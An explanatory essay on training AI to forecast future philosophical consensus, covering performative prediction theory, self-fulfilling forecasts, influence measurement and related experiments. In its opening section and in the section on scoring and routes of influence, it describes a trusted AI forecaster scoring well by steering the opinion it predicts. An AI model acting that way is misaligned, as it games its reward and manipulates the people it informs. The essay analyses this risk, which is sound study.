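# When AI forecasts of future philosophical consensus change that consensus

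## Future agreement as a training target, and forecasts that change their own outcome

Developers train AI systems by rewarding good answers, which requires a way to tell good answers from bad ones that is rarely available in philosophy. One proposal is to reward a system for predicting what philosophers, or the public, will agree on at some later date, using that later agreement as the answer key. But people react to forecasts, so a forecast of opinion can change the opinion it is about, a problem economists and sociologists noticed long before anyone could build such a system. A model that many people consult and trust could then score well by steering, which means choosing a forecast for its effect on the outcome rather than for its accuracy.

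### Why later agreement looks like an answer key

Programmers can test code, and software can check formal proofs, but no experiment will settle whether the future already exists, as some philosophers of time hold, or whether consequences alone make an act right. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research group Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog describes several ways to train AI on such questions anyway. Two of them do so without checking the philosophical answers themselves. In one, human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning rather than their conclusions, the best systems grade the next generation, and so on. This requires graders who can recognise philosophy better than their own. The other, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is to train many systems that form beliefs by different rules, find out which does best on questions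 with checkable answers, and then trust that one on philosophy. This requires good reasoning in mathematics or forecasting to carry over to ethics, and Bentham's Bulldog grants that it may not.

A *consensus target* makes the comparison possible. It is future agreement among philosophers or the public, used as the answer against which developers train or score a model. One example is the *2046 question* of whether most respondents to a 2046 survey of philosophers will accept thesis T, where T can be any contested claim. Forecasts can be scored once the survey results are in. Developers can try the method without waiting twenty years, because a model whose training data stop in some past year can answer questions about surveys held afterwards. People have made such forecasts without AI. According to The Gayly's *In 1998, Americans predicted same-sex marriage would be legal today*, Gallup and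 USA Today asked 1,055 Americans in 1998 about life in 2025, and most expected gay marriage to be legal and commonplace. They were right at least about its legality.

The main reason to let future agreement stand in for truth is that philosophers do seem to drop bad theories. Serious thinkers once held logical positivism, roughly the doctrine that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by logic or can be checked by observation, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks it plausible that philosophers now know it to be false. If argument tends to weed out errors, the majority view in 2046 is better evidence about T than today's majority view. If moral facts are facts about what people would value under ideal conditions, as one view of ethics holds, then agreement reached under good conditions comes close to being the answer. But nobody can verify that view of ethics either, and agreement has no such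 link to truth on the nature of time or the existence of God. In most of philosophy, then, later agreement is only evidence, and only to the extent that arguments produced it.

### Two attempts to forecast values

In *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, Ghenis (2026) objects that current training methods fit AI systems to what people prefer now, even though values change. He proposes "value forecasting", or predicting where values are heading, as an alternative. He tests it on the General Social Survey, which has tracked American attitudes since 1972.

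In a first test, Ghenis gave an older OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the survey's figures up to 2010 and asked it to predict those of 2024 on 16 questions. Its answers were off by 6.4 percentage points on average, compared with 9.2 for assuming no change. It got the direction of change right on 14 of the 16 questions according to his table, though his text says 15. This is weaker evidence than a real fourteen-year forecast would be, because the model's training data ran to September 2021 and may well have included a decade of survey results from after 2010. Ghenis acknowledges this risk.

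The cleaner test used GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023, before the 2024 survey began. The prompt listed the share of Americans who called same-sex relations "not wrong at all", from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. GPT-4o forecast 69% for 2024, with a 90% interval of 66% to 72%, but the survey found 54.7%.

Ghenis considers two possible causes, a political backlash and the survey's move from face-to-face interviews towards the web, where people may answer sensitive questions more candidly. NORC, which runs the survey, reports in *America's Social Mirror* (2025) that a 2022 experiment found equivalent estimates whichever mode interviewers offered first. But both arms of that experiment mixed the two modes, so it doesn't show how either arm's estimates compare with those from the old interviews. This matters for a consensus target because a new questionnaire format could decide the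 2046 question even if no philosopher changed her mind.

Ghenis responds to the missed forecast by predicting the values people would hold under stated conditions, such as material abundance and open deliberation, rather than at a particular date. Those values may be closer to what we want an AI to respect. But the predictions can no longer be checked against surveys, which was the method's main attraction, because surveys can't measure what people would think under conditions that have not come about. Ghenis adds that a forecast has no moral authority by itself.

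*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers a longer timescale. The researchers gathered 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, nearly all of it English, and further trained two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 on the text of each century. The resulting 18 models represent the people of their time. Each model answers 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas and worldviews, and the researchers reduce its answers to 19 numbers. Two sets of values count as close when the vectors formed by their 19 numbers point in similar directions.

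The researchers built three tasks on these stand-ins. In PG-Follow, an AI has to keep up with values as they change from century to century, and in PG-Predict, it earns more for matching the values of later centuries. The AI can't affect the course of history in either task. In PG-Coevolve it can, because at every step the researchers train the human stand-in on the AI's own outputs while the AI learns from the stand-in. The AI's task is to influence the stand-in, and its score depends on how close the stand-in comes to where real history went. This task makes sense only because there is a record of what happened without any AI. The 2046 question will have no such record, because AI will be part of the only history there is.

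The results give little evidence yet on whether a machine can anticipate moral change. Retraining on each century's preferences scored 31.7 on PG-Predict, slightly ahead of the best method that extrapolated the trend (31.3). On PG-Coevolve an extrapolating method led 39.0 to 38.6, but two of the four extrapolating runs damaged the model so badly that it could not follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and concede that their stand-ins reflect historical trends only to a limited degree.

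### From Morgenstern to Oedipus

The worry behind PG-Coevolve is almost a century old. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*, he reasoned that a forecast published with enough authority sets off economic activity that changes the quantity being forecast. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in 1954 that under certain conditions some published forecast can still come true. Machine learning researchers, including Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, now study this problem as *performative prediction*, meaning a prediction that, once released, changes the outcome it predicts.

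In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton introduced the now everyday term for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He gave the example of an invented bank that is ruined because depositors hear it is failing and rush to withdraw their money. The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) notes that he mainly applied the idea to racial discrimination, and lists Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" as another name for it. Popper's idea was a little broader, since it covered any influence of a prediction on the predicted event, including influence that prevents it. He chose the name because the oracle in the Greek story helps to cause the murder it foretells, when Oedipus tries to escape the prophecy and kills a stranger who is his father.

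AI safety researchers use the word *oracle* for an AI system that only answers questions. A forecaster of philosophical opinion is an oracle in this sense, since its only action is to give answers that people may believe.

A forecast is *self-fulfilling* when releasing it moves the outcome towards the forecast, and *self-defeating* when releasing it moves the outcome away. For example, a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip and displays it prominently, so the visitor watches it. In the standard example of a self-defeating forecast, an economist predicts a wheat glut and low prices, growers believe him and plant something else, and the price doesn't fall. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, uses the wheat example to define self-defeating theories without relying on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. A theory is self-defeating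 if its predictions came true before people believed them and failed afterwards because people believed them. This definition works for wheat, which has a new price every season, but the 2046 question resolves only once, so there is no earlier outcome to compare it with.

Harel also concludes that only self-defeating forecasts are a problem for prediction, since a self-fulfilling forecast can only help the forecaster. This is correct for someone who cares only about accuracy. Someone who wants to use agreement as evidence about T should draw the opposite lesson, because a self-fulfilling forecast scores well while undermining that evidence in a way the score doesn't show.

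### Three routes from an AI system to later opinion

Publication is the most visible way a forecast can change its own outcome. Suppose a system with a good record forecasts an 80% chance that most philosophers will accept thesis T by 2046. A graduate student who reads this may choose a dissertation topic based on which side looks likely to win, and a contrarian may attack T because it looks likely to win. The system's builder has almost complete control over publication, including whether, when and to whom to release the number, and how much supporting argument to include.

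Everyday answers are a second route of influence, even when they contain no forecast. People ask chatbots whether eating meat is wrong or whether a fetus is a person, and the replies lean one way or another. Qiu and colleagues note that AI systems already work as personal assistants, romantic partners and schoolteachers, and cite an experiment in which writing with an opinionated model shifted the writers' own views. A builder who also runs an assistant can decide how that assistant discusses T. The builder has no control over other companies' assistants, and any of them with web access may repeat the forecast.

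The third route is through the essays, forum posts and reference articles that AI systems now write, which later readers and later models learn from. A developer can try to filter any AI-written text it recognises out of its own training data, but it cannot remove that text from the web. Some of the philosophers who answer in 2046 will have grown up reading it.

Keeping a forecast secret therefore closes only the first route. If the forecaster and a popular assistant are versions of one model, the assistant may spend twenty years discussing T with students, and the survey results will then partly reflect the model's own influence. Training does not necessarily encourage the model to exploit this. A score given only to the forecast rewards changes in the forecast, and it affects the assistant's everyday answers only if the same reward also shapes the assistant, directly or through shared training.

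### Scoring a forecast without influence

A forecast that has no influence on the outcome gives a baseline for seeing what influence changes. A forecaster answers the 2046 question with a probability p. Its *Brier loss*, where lower is better, is the squared difference between p and the survey outcome, which is 1 if most respondents accept T and 0 otherwise. Suppose the forecaster believes that the chance of a yes is 0.7 and that nobody will read its answer before 2046.

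| Announced p | Loss if yes | Loss if no | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The last column weights a yes by 0.7 and a no by 0.3. Announcing the true belief gives the lowest expected loss, and exaggeration costs as much as equal timidity. This is no accident of the numbers. Write q for the forecaster's belief, and the expected loss is

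q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p = q. A rule with this property is a *proper scoring rule*: a forecaster does best by reporting its true belief, provided the report does not affect the outcome. Not every reasonable-looking rule qualifies. If the loss were the plain distance between p and the outcome, an honest 0.7 would cost 0.42 on average and a blustering 1.0 only 0.30.

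Ghenis notes that the Brier loss has become a standard measure of AI forecasters. The 0.25 in the first row is the score for pure guessing, and early GPT-4 models scored about the same.

An honest forecast leaves only the term q(1 − q), 0.21 here, which no choice of p can reduce while q is fixed. Once philosophers read the forecast, q depends on p, and the algebra no longer guarantees that an honest forecast scores best.

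## Modelling how a published forecast moves later opinion

The *response function* f gives the real probability of a yes on the 2046 question, f(p), after philosophers read a forecast of p. A yes means that most respondents accept thesis T. For example, f(0.60) = 0.39 means that announcing 60% leaves a 39% chance of a yes, so the forecast is 21 points too high. A *self-consistent forecast* is still correct after people have read it, which means f(p) = p. Mathematicians call such a number a fixed point of f.

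The *influence slope* α is how much the real probability changes per unit change in the announced probability. If α is 0.3, raising the announced probability by 10 points raises the real one by 3. The *unread baseline* is the probability of a yes if nobody sees the forecast. The forecaster has to estimate it separately, because f only covers what happens after a forecast is published.

To estimate f for a real question, a builder first decides how to release the forecast, since a bare figure in a database will move opinion less than the same figure with a persuasive essay attached. She then takes several possible announcements, say 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, estimates the chance of a yes if that figure were public until 2046, and draws a curve through her estimates. With the announced probability on the horizontal axis and the real probability on the vertical axis, the self-consistent forecasts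 are where the curve meets the diagonal.

### The 1954 proofs

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, from topology, to show that some public prediction can come true even if people react to every announcement, so the curve can meet the diagonal. Morgenstern had feared that every announcement might turn out wrong. In reply, *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which can change them. It dealt with market prices, while Simon, in the same year, dealt with election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the leader or the underdog.

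For a single forecast, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a version of Simon's argument that can be shown on a graph. If f(p) is the probability that results from publishing the forecast p, the forecast is self-consistent when f(p) = p. The graph of f runs from the left edge of a unit square to the right edge, so if f has no jumps, it must touch the diagonal where f(p) = p. This is because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so f(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1, and must equal 0 somewhere. The result holds even for a contrary public with f(p) = 1 − p, where announcing 50% is self-consistent. Grunberg (1986) put the claim a little more cautiously in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, writing that in most self-defeating cases at least one correct prediction exists "conceptually".

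Simon's 1954 proof needs f to be continuous, so that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the outcome jump. Suppose a forecast of 50% or more brings headlines that T is winning, which cause a backlash. If f(p) is 0.70 below 50% and 0.30 from 50% upwards, no forecast is self-consistent. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Henshel (1995) for the objection that continuous reactions are socially unrealistic, so Simon's result rarely applies. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) objected that Simon had misapplied Brouwer's theorem and that the real burden of his proof was sociological rather than mathematical.

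Continuity is a fairly mild assumption for the 2046 question, although the critics are right that no theorem can show how people react. The survey will have many respondents, and if they change their minds at different announced values, each change moves the total only slightly. The total would jump only if many of them changed their minds at the same value, most likely 50%.

In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) showed that in a model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. An AI forecaster would use a great deal of data, so it could face the same problem, but the result may not carry over because philosophical opinion isn't a market.

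*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) removes the need for continuity by letting the forecaster choose between announcements at random. In the backlash example, a forecaster could toss a coin between 49% and 50%. The average announcement would be 49.5%, close to the average chance of a yes, which would be 50%. But if philosophers see the 49% forecast, the chance of a yes is 70%. Perdomo's guarantee concerns averages over many forecasts, and his method learns from many observed outcomes, whereas the 2046 question will have only one.

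Even where a self-consistent forecast exists, the forecaster has to find it. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) points out that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model the forecaster must know all of f, including how far people will believe her, and that each degree of belief can give a different answer. How serious this problem is depends on the shape of f.

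### Case A: readers average

Suppose that without any forecast the chance of a yes is 30%, and that reading one moves opinion part of the way towards the announced number. If the forecast gets weight α and the unread baseline gets the rest, then

f(p) = (1 − α) × 0.30 + α × p = 0.30 + α(p − 0.30).

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses straight lines of this kind in its simulations. With α = 0.3, announcing 60% gives a real chance of 39%. If the forecaster then announces 39%, the real chance becomes 32.7%, and announcing that gives 30.8%. Each announcement is three-tenths as far from the 30% baseline as the one before, so the announcements converge on 30%.

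The self-consistent forecast satisfies f(p) = p. Subtracting 0.30 from both sides gives p − 0.30 = α(p − 0.30), which is true only at p = 0.30 unless α is 1. In case A, the self-consistent forecast is therefore the unread baseline, so the forecaster can announce 30% and be right without knowing how much people trust her. If α is exactly 1, every forecast comes true, and the survey result can't show what philosophers would have thought without the forecast.

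A negative α makes the forecast self-defeating. With α = −0.4, announcing 60% lowers the real chance to 18%, announcing 18% raises it to 34.8%, and announcing 34.8% lowers it to 28.1%. The announcements alternately overshoot and undershoot but settle at 30%. In a linear model, α can't be much lower than this, because below about −0.43 an announcement of 100% would give a negative probability.

The self-consistent forecast matches the baseline only if announcing 30% changes nothing. If philosophers had instead thought the question evenly balanced, they would react to the distance between the forecast and 50%, so that f(p) = 0.30 + 0.3(p − 0.50). Publishing 30% would then count against T and lower the chance to 24%. The self-consistent forecast would be 21.4%, almost nine points below the baseline. A builder who wants to use case A therefore has to know what her readers already expect.

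### Case B: opinion tips

Oesterheld and colleagues also give an example with several self-consistent forecasts. A newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Adapted to the 2046 question, with slightly weaker reactions, their formula is

f(p) = p − 1.4(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% is still accurate after it is published. Suppose the chance would be 50% if nobody read the forecast. The natural forecast is then 50%, but publishing it lowers the chance to 47.8%. If the forecaster publishes a corrected figure, the chance falls again.

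The table follows a forecaster who always replaces her last announcement with the real probability it produced. All figures are percentages.

| Announcement | Case A, α = 0.3 | Case A, α = −0.4 | Case B, starting at 50 | Case B, starting at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 60 | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| 2nd | 39 | 18 | 47.8 | 71.7 |
| 3rd | 32.7 | 34.8 | 45.0 | 73.5 |
| 4th | 30.8 | 28.1 | 41.7 | 75.5 |
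| 5th | 30.2 | 30.8 | 37.8 | 77.6 |
| 11th | 30.0 | 30.0 | 12.7 | 87.4 |

In case B, the announced forecasts drift to 10% if they start at 50%, and to 90% if they start at 70%. The forecaster does not want to influence anyone and corrects every error she finds, but her first forecast still determines whether T becomes very unlikely or very likely to win.

The forecast of 60% is self-consistent but unstable. A forecaster could hold opinion there only by announcing exactly 60%. Near 60% the slope of f is 1.21, so a one-point error in the announcement becomes one of about 1.2 points in the outcome, and further corrections enlarge it. Near 10% the slope is 0.44 and near 90% it is 0.66, so errors there shrink.

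These calculations assume that readers react only to the latest forecast. So does the standard framework, in which releasing the same model always has the same effect, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain. But philosophers who saw a forecast fall from 50% to 38% might react to the fall itself. A builder who expects to publish revisions up to 2046 would need a version of f that accounts for earlier forecasts.

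### Performative stability and performative optimality

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, with Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, gave machine learning two definitions of a good model when predictions change outcomes. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have done better on the data that its own release produced. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better once each model is judged on the data that its own release produces. Write θ for a model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of data after its release, and ℓ(Z; θ) for its loss on a data point Z. The stable model θ_PS and the optimal model θ_PO then satisfy

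θ_PS = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_PS),

θ_PO = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

The stability and optimality tests differ only in the last term. The stability test compares models with the world held fixed, whereas the optimality test lets the world change with each model.

For a single forecast, let L(p, q) be the expected loss from announcing p when the real probability is q. A forecast s is stable if p = s minimises L(p, f(s)), and optimal if p = s minimises L(p, f(p)). Oesterheld and colleagues note that, under a proper scoring rule, a forecast is stable exactly when it is self-consistent. The word "stable" can mislead, because the 60% forecast in case B is performatively stable even though the smallest error moves opinion away from 60%.

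The 2020 paper illustrates the difference between stable and optimal forecasts with a biased coin. In a simplified version with numbers filled in, the coin lands heads with probability 0.60 + 0.2(p − 0.5) when the forecaster announces p. The stable forecast is 62.5%, which is also the probability of heads once it is announced. The optimal forecast under the Brier loss is 66.7%, although the coin then lands heads only 63.3% of the time. Its expected loss is 0.2333, against 0.2344 for the stable forecast, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. The stable and optimal forecasts also differ for the 2046 question, where the optimal forecast is 15% in case A with α = 0.3, and 100% in case B.

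The gap in the coin example is small, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that stable solutions can be far from optimal. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), neither stability nor optimality implies the other in general, and optimality is harder to verify. To check stability, a developer releases a model, collects the resulting data and checks whether another model fits them better. To check optimality, she would also need to know what data every other model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data that result from releasing a stable model never contradict it. In case B, a forecaster who publishes 10% and one who publishes 90% would both pass the stability check, given enough similar questions to test them on.

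Perdomo and his co-authors also proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if the model's effect on the data is weak enough. For one probability under the Brier loss, this condition means that the slope of f must be between −1 and 1 everywhere. Case A meets the condition for both values of α, but Case B does not, because its slope is above 1 for announcements between 30% and about 77%.

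### Which case fits a community of philosophers

A philosopher who treats the forecast as one piece of evidence among many will usually move less than the forecast does. Case A is therefore the better model if respondents form their views mainly from arguments, answer the survey anonymously and gain little from being on the winning side. Most respondents won't be specialists on T, and they may reasonably defer to a trusted forecast as a sign of what specialists will come to think. This deference raises α, perhaps a long way, but α stays below 1 because respondents still average the forecast with their other evidence.

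Case B requires reactions that cause further reactions, and academic prestige could produce them. Suppose a forecast of 70% leads departments to hire defenders of T, who then train students and review papers. T looks stronger each year because it looked strong the year before, and a forecast of 30% could weaken it through the same process. A community with few jobs and strong fashions is more likely to tip than one where people can hold unpopular views without being penalised.

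Contrarians, such as a philosopher who makes her name by attacking the expected winner, contribute a negative slope, and if there are enough of them, the self-defeating variant of case A fits best. Palacio-Vera models both temperaments. His "trackers" do what they expect most others to do, as depositors do in a bank run, and his "hermits" do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy. With a significant share of hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people believe her. With trackers alone, a fully believed forecast can come true even where no correct private forecast was possible. The model is theoretical, but it gives a builder a reason to find out how many philosophers would move towards a predicted majority and how many would move away.

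The wording of the question matters as well. The 2046 question asks whether *most* respondents accept T, and near an even split a small change in the share of supporters makes a large change in the chance of a majority. Suppose that announcing 40% leads to an expected share of 48%, that announcing 60% leads to one of 52%, and that the final share is normally distributed around either value with a standard deviation of five points. The chance of a majority is then about 34% after the lower announcement and 66% after the higher one. A 20-point change in the forecast therefore moves the chance of a majority by about 31 points, a slope of about 1.6, although the expected share changes by only 4 points. A community of mild averagers can therefore behave like case B when the question has a threshold in the middle of opinion. A question about the share itself would have a much gentler slope.

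A builder also cannot rule out tipping by measuring α at one point. In case B, raising the announcement from 10% to 20% raises the real chance from 10% to 16%, a slope of about 0.6 that looks like ordinary averaging. To detect tipping, she would have to test announcements in the middle of the range, where the slope rises above 1.

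## Measuring how far AI systems move opinion

The builder of a forecaster has to measure the influence slope α, because it can't be derived from any theory of academic life. The direct way is to show different philosophers different forecasts and later ask them what they think of T. The closest published experiments used members of the public and measured choices, tastes, policy attitudes or beliefs about science. They still give some idea of which kinds of AI influence are large and which fade.

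### Randomising the forecast

Suppose a builder recruits 900 philosophers and randomly assigns them to three groups of 300. One group sees no forecast, another reads that T has a 30% chance of majority support in 2046, and the third reads that it has a 70% chance. A year later she asks all 900 whether they accept T. Because the groups were assigned at random, any large difference between them must come from the forecasts. If 46% of those who read the 30% forecast accept T, and 52% of those who read the 70% forecast do, then a 40-point difference in the forecast produced a 6-point difference in support, a slope of 0.15. The group that saw no forecast helps her estimate the unread baseline. If 47% of that group accept T, the high forecast accounts for 5 of the 6 points.

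This slope concerns the share of supporters, not the chance of a majority. If the final share again varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of five points, the chance of a majority is 21% after the low forecast and 66% after the high one, which makes α about 1.1. A six-point effect, which most people would call small, could be enough for opinion to tip here.

Effects of this size are also hard to detect. With 300 yes-or-no answers per group, the margin of error on the 6-point difference is about 8 points, so the slope could be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.35. Narrowing the margin on the slope to 0.05 would take about 4,800 philosophers per group, but the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of philosophers drew only 1,785 respondents in all. The experiment would need fewer people if everyone rated their agreement with T from 0 to 100 before and after. If individual changes have a standard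 deviation of 15 points, the margin on the slope would be about 0.06 with 300 people per group, although the experiment would then measure average agreement rather than the share who accept T.

Showing people an invented forecast deceives them and, if the forecast leaks, the profession too. The builder can avoid this by running her forecaster several times and showing each group a different real forecast, provided the forecasts differ enough to be worth comparing.

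A harder problem is that philosophers talk to each other. If half a department has read the 70% forecast, the other half will soon hear about it, which makes the groups more alike and the measured slope too low. The experiment also leaves out what happens when a forecast is public and everyone knows that everyone else has read it, which is when a hiring committee might start to act on it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make a similar point about online experiments: an effect measured on individual users carries over to the whole population only if users don't influence one another. That is plausible for clicks on a search page over a short period, but not for philosophers over twenty years. The builder could instead randomise whole departments, or randomise theses by publishing forecasts on 100 contested claims, withholding them on another 100 and comparing how opinion moves on each set. Randomising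 theses captures the public effects as well as the private ones, but it gives an average slope over many theses, which is weak evidence about the slope for T.

### What a record of past forecasts can show

A builder who has already published forecasts on a few hundred theses may be able to estimate α from her records. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, studied when this is possible. They train a second model to predict each outcome from the facts the forecaster used and the forecast it gave. The second model can then estimate what would have happened under a different forecast.

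The effect of a forecast is hard to measure from past records because the forecast usually depends entirely on the facts the forecaster was given. Suppose that later support for a thesis equals ax + bp, where x is current support and p is the forecast, and that the forecaster always announces p = x. Later support is then (a + b)x, so the records reveal only the sum a + b. If that sum is 1, the records fit a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, where the forecast hardly matters, exactly as well as a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, where it matters more than current support. More records of the same kind won't distinguish the two cases. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that the effect of a deterministic forecast can't in general be recovered from such data.

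They also found conditions under which the records can show how forecasts affect opinion. The simplest is some randomness in the forecasts, such as the noise that some systems add to protect privacy. If the noise is small, the records show only the effect of small changes in the forecast. Another is a forecasting model more complicated than the process it forecasts. If the forecast p curves with x while the direct effect of x is a straight line, any curve in the outcomes must come from the forecasts. This requires the builder to assume that opinion follows a simpler rule than her model does, and she probably built a complicated model because she doubted that.

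Categorical forecasts also make it easier to measure a forecast's effect on opinion. If the forecaster publishes only "likely" or "unlikely", theses just above and just below the cut-off are nearly identical except for the label, so a jump in later support between them measures the label's effect. Without further assumptions, this method gives the effect only for theses near the cut-off.

The researchers checked these conditions on US census income data, adding simulated effects of prediction. When one of the conditions held, the second model gave good estimates for new forecasters. When none held, including the old forecasts as an input made its estimates worse.

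This method assumes that a forecast affects only the case it is about, but a forecast that moral realism will win might change opinions on moral knowledge and on God. The method also requires developers to log both the outcomes and the forecasts that people saw. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention an evaluation of Wisconsin's early warning system for pupils at risk of dropping out, in which Perdomo and colleagues used the method to test whether predictions changed outcomes. The slope there ought to be negative, because a school that receives a warning can try to keep the pupil.

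### Performative power

The influence slope measures how much opinion moves per point of forecast. A regulator may care more about the most that a company could do if it tried. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of this for competition cases against digital platforms. The *performative power* of a firm is the largest average change it could cause in a population through any of the actions open to it:

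P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here U is the population, and the sum runs over its members u. F is the set of actions the firm can take, z(u) is the data on person u as things stand, z_f(u) is what those data would be if the firm took action f, and dist measures the distance between the two. For the 2046 question, U could be the philosophers who will answer the survey, F the forecasts the company could publish, and z(u) each philosopher's agreement with T on a scale from 0 to 100.

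Performative power measures distances, which are never negative, so movements in opposite directions don't cancel out. If a forecast polarises the profession, moving half of it ten points towards T and the other half ten points away, the slope α may well be zero, but performative power is at least 10.

The measured effect of any single action is a lower bound on P, so researchers can show that P is at least a certain size without testing every possible action. Hardt and colleagues also proved that a firm that takes its effect on people into account can improve its prediction score by at most a constant times P, compared with a firm that fits existing data. A forecaster that can't influence anyone therefore gains nothing by trying to steer them.

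A system's reach matters as much as its effect on each user. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a thought experiment in which a shopping site gets 80% of its search-engine visitors through Google, and 70% of those arrive while the site is among the top two results. An online experiment had found that consistent down-ranking could distort traffic to the first result by as much as 66%. They multiply 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, where the second 0.8 allows for a weaker effect in second place, and conclude that Google can influence about 30% of the site's traffic. The same arithmetic works for a forecaster. If a fifth of respondents read its forecasts, and reading one moves their opinion by 5 points, the average movement across all respondents is 1 point, assuming that readers don't influence non-readers.

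Competition can reduce performative power. In the model that Hardt and colleagues analysed, even two firms have none if they offer perfect substitutes, because users can leave. This is less reassuring for forecasts of opinion. If two companies train on the same philosophy journals and announce the same forecast, a reader who switches between them is still influenced in the same way.

### Telling people what an AI predicts

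The experiment closest to an AI forecast of human behaviour is a version of Newcomb's problem played for real money, reported in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026). Box A always holds $1, and box B holds either $3 or nothing. A participant can take both boxes or only box B. The researchers told participants that an AI system had already predicted their choice, and that box B held $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take box B alone. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only box B. Other participants played the same game with a random device in place of the AI. No AI actually made any predictions, and participants received no information about the supposed AI's accuracy.

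The table gives the share of people who gave up the sure reward. The third study replaced the boxes with three everyday scenarios: a job interview, a data coupon and an application for freelance work.

| Study | No prediction | AI prediction | Human expert's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: boxes, 200 people | 26.0% | 41.0% | not tested |
| 2: boxes, 601 people | 15.3% | 45.0%, or 42.0% after a short chat with the AI | not tested |
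| 3: scenarios, 303 people | 10.6% | 26.7% | 36.6% |

Pooling the first two studies, Naito and Shirado found that the supposed AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39, with a 95% interval from 2.45 to 4.70. Odds are the share who do something divided by the share who don't, so this doesn't mean that 3.39 times as many people gave it up. The abstract's claim that over 40% of participants treated AI as an authority on their own behaviour is too strong, because between 15% and 26% gave up the dollar even when a random device filled the box. The supposed AI prediction raised that share by 15 percentage points in one study and about 28 in the other.

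In a fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and learned the result after each. Half were always given the prediction "box B only", and the other half were always given "both boxes". The accuracy of these fixed predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, which Naito and Shirado describe as a self-fulfilling prophecy. If they are right, a predictor's accuracy can rise because it is influencing people's choices, even when its predictions have not improved.

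However, much of the rise has a simpler explanation. The rise came mainly from people whose prediction was always "both boxes". Box B was always empty for them, so anyone who took it alone got nothing and had a good reason to take both boxes next time, whatever they thought of the AI. The study had no group that repeated the game without predictions, so it can't separate the influence of the prediction from ordinary learning about money. There is some evidence that the prediction itself mattered, because 30.6% of the people always predicted to take both boxes still took only box B in the last round, twice the share in the one-round game with a random device.

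The experiments also measured choices about money rather than views on contested questions, and each prediction concerned the participant's own next move. A philosopher who reads that most of her colleagues will accept T has no dollar at stake and receives no prediction about herself in particular. However, participants who scored higher on AI literacy were more likely to give up the dollar, which is a reason to doubt that sophistication would protect philosophers.

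### Telling people what others think

Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts tested the effect of false information about popularity in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008). More than 12,000 people visited a website where they could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors could see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. In some copies of the site, the researchers then reversed these figures, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. Most songs moved towards their false rank, but the best songs recovered in the long run. Visitors to the altered copies also downloaded fewer songs overall.

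This is encouraging if good arguments behave like good songs, because a false forecast could then help a weak thesis for some years but not keep a strong one down forever. However, the songs that recovered did so because people kept listening to them, and a listener can judge a song in three minutes. A philosopher may need years to judge a thesis, and she will spend them only if she thinks it has a future.

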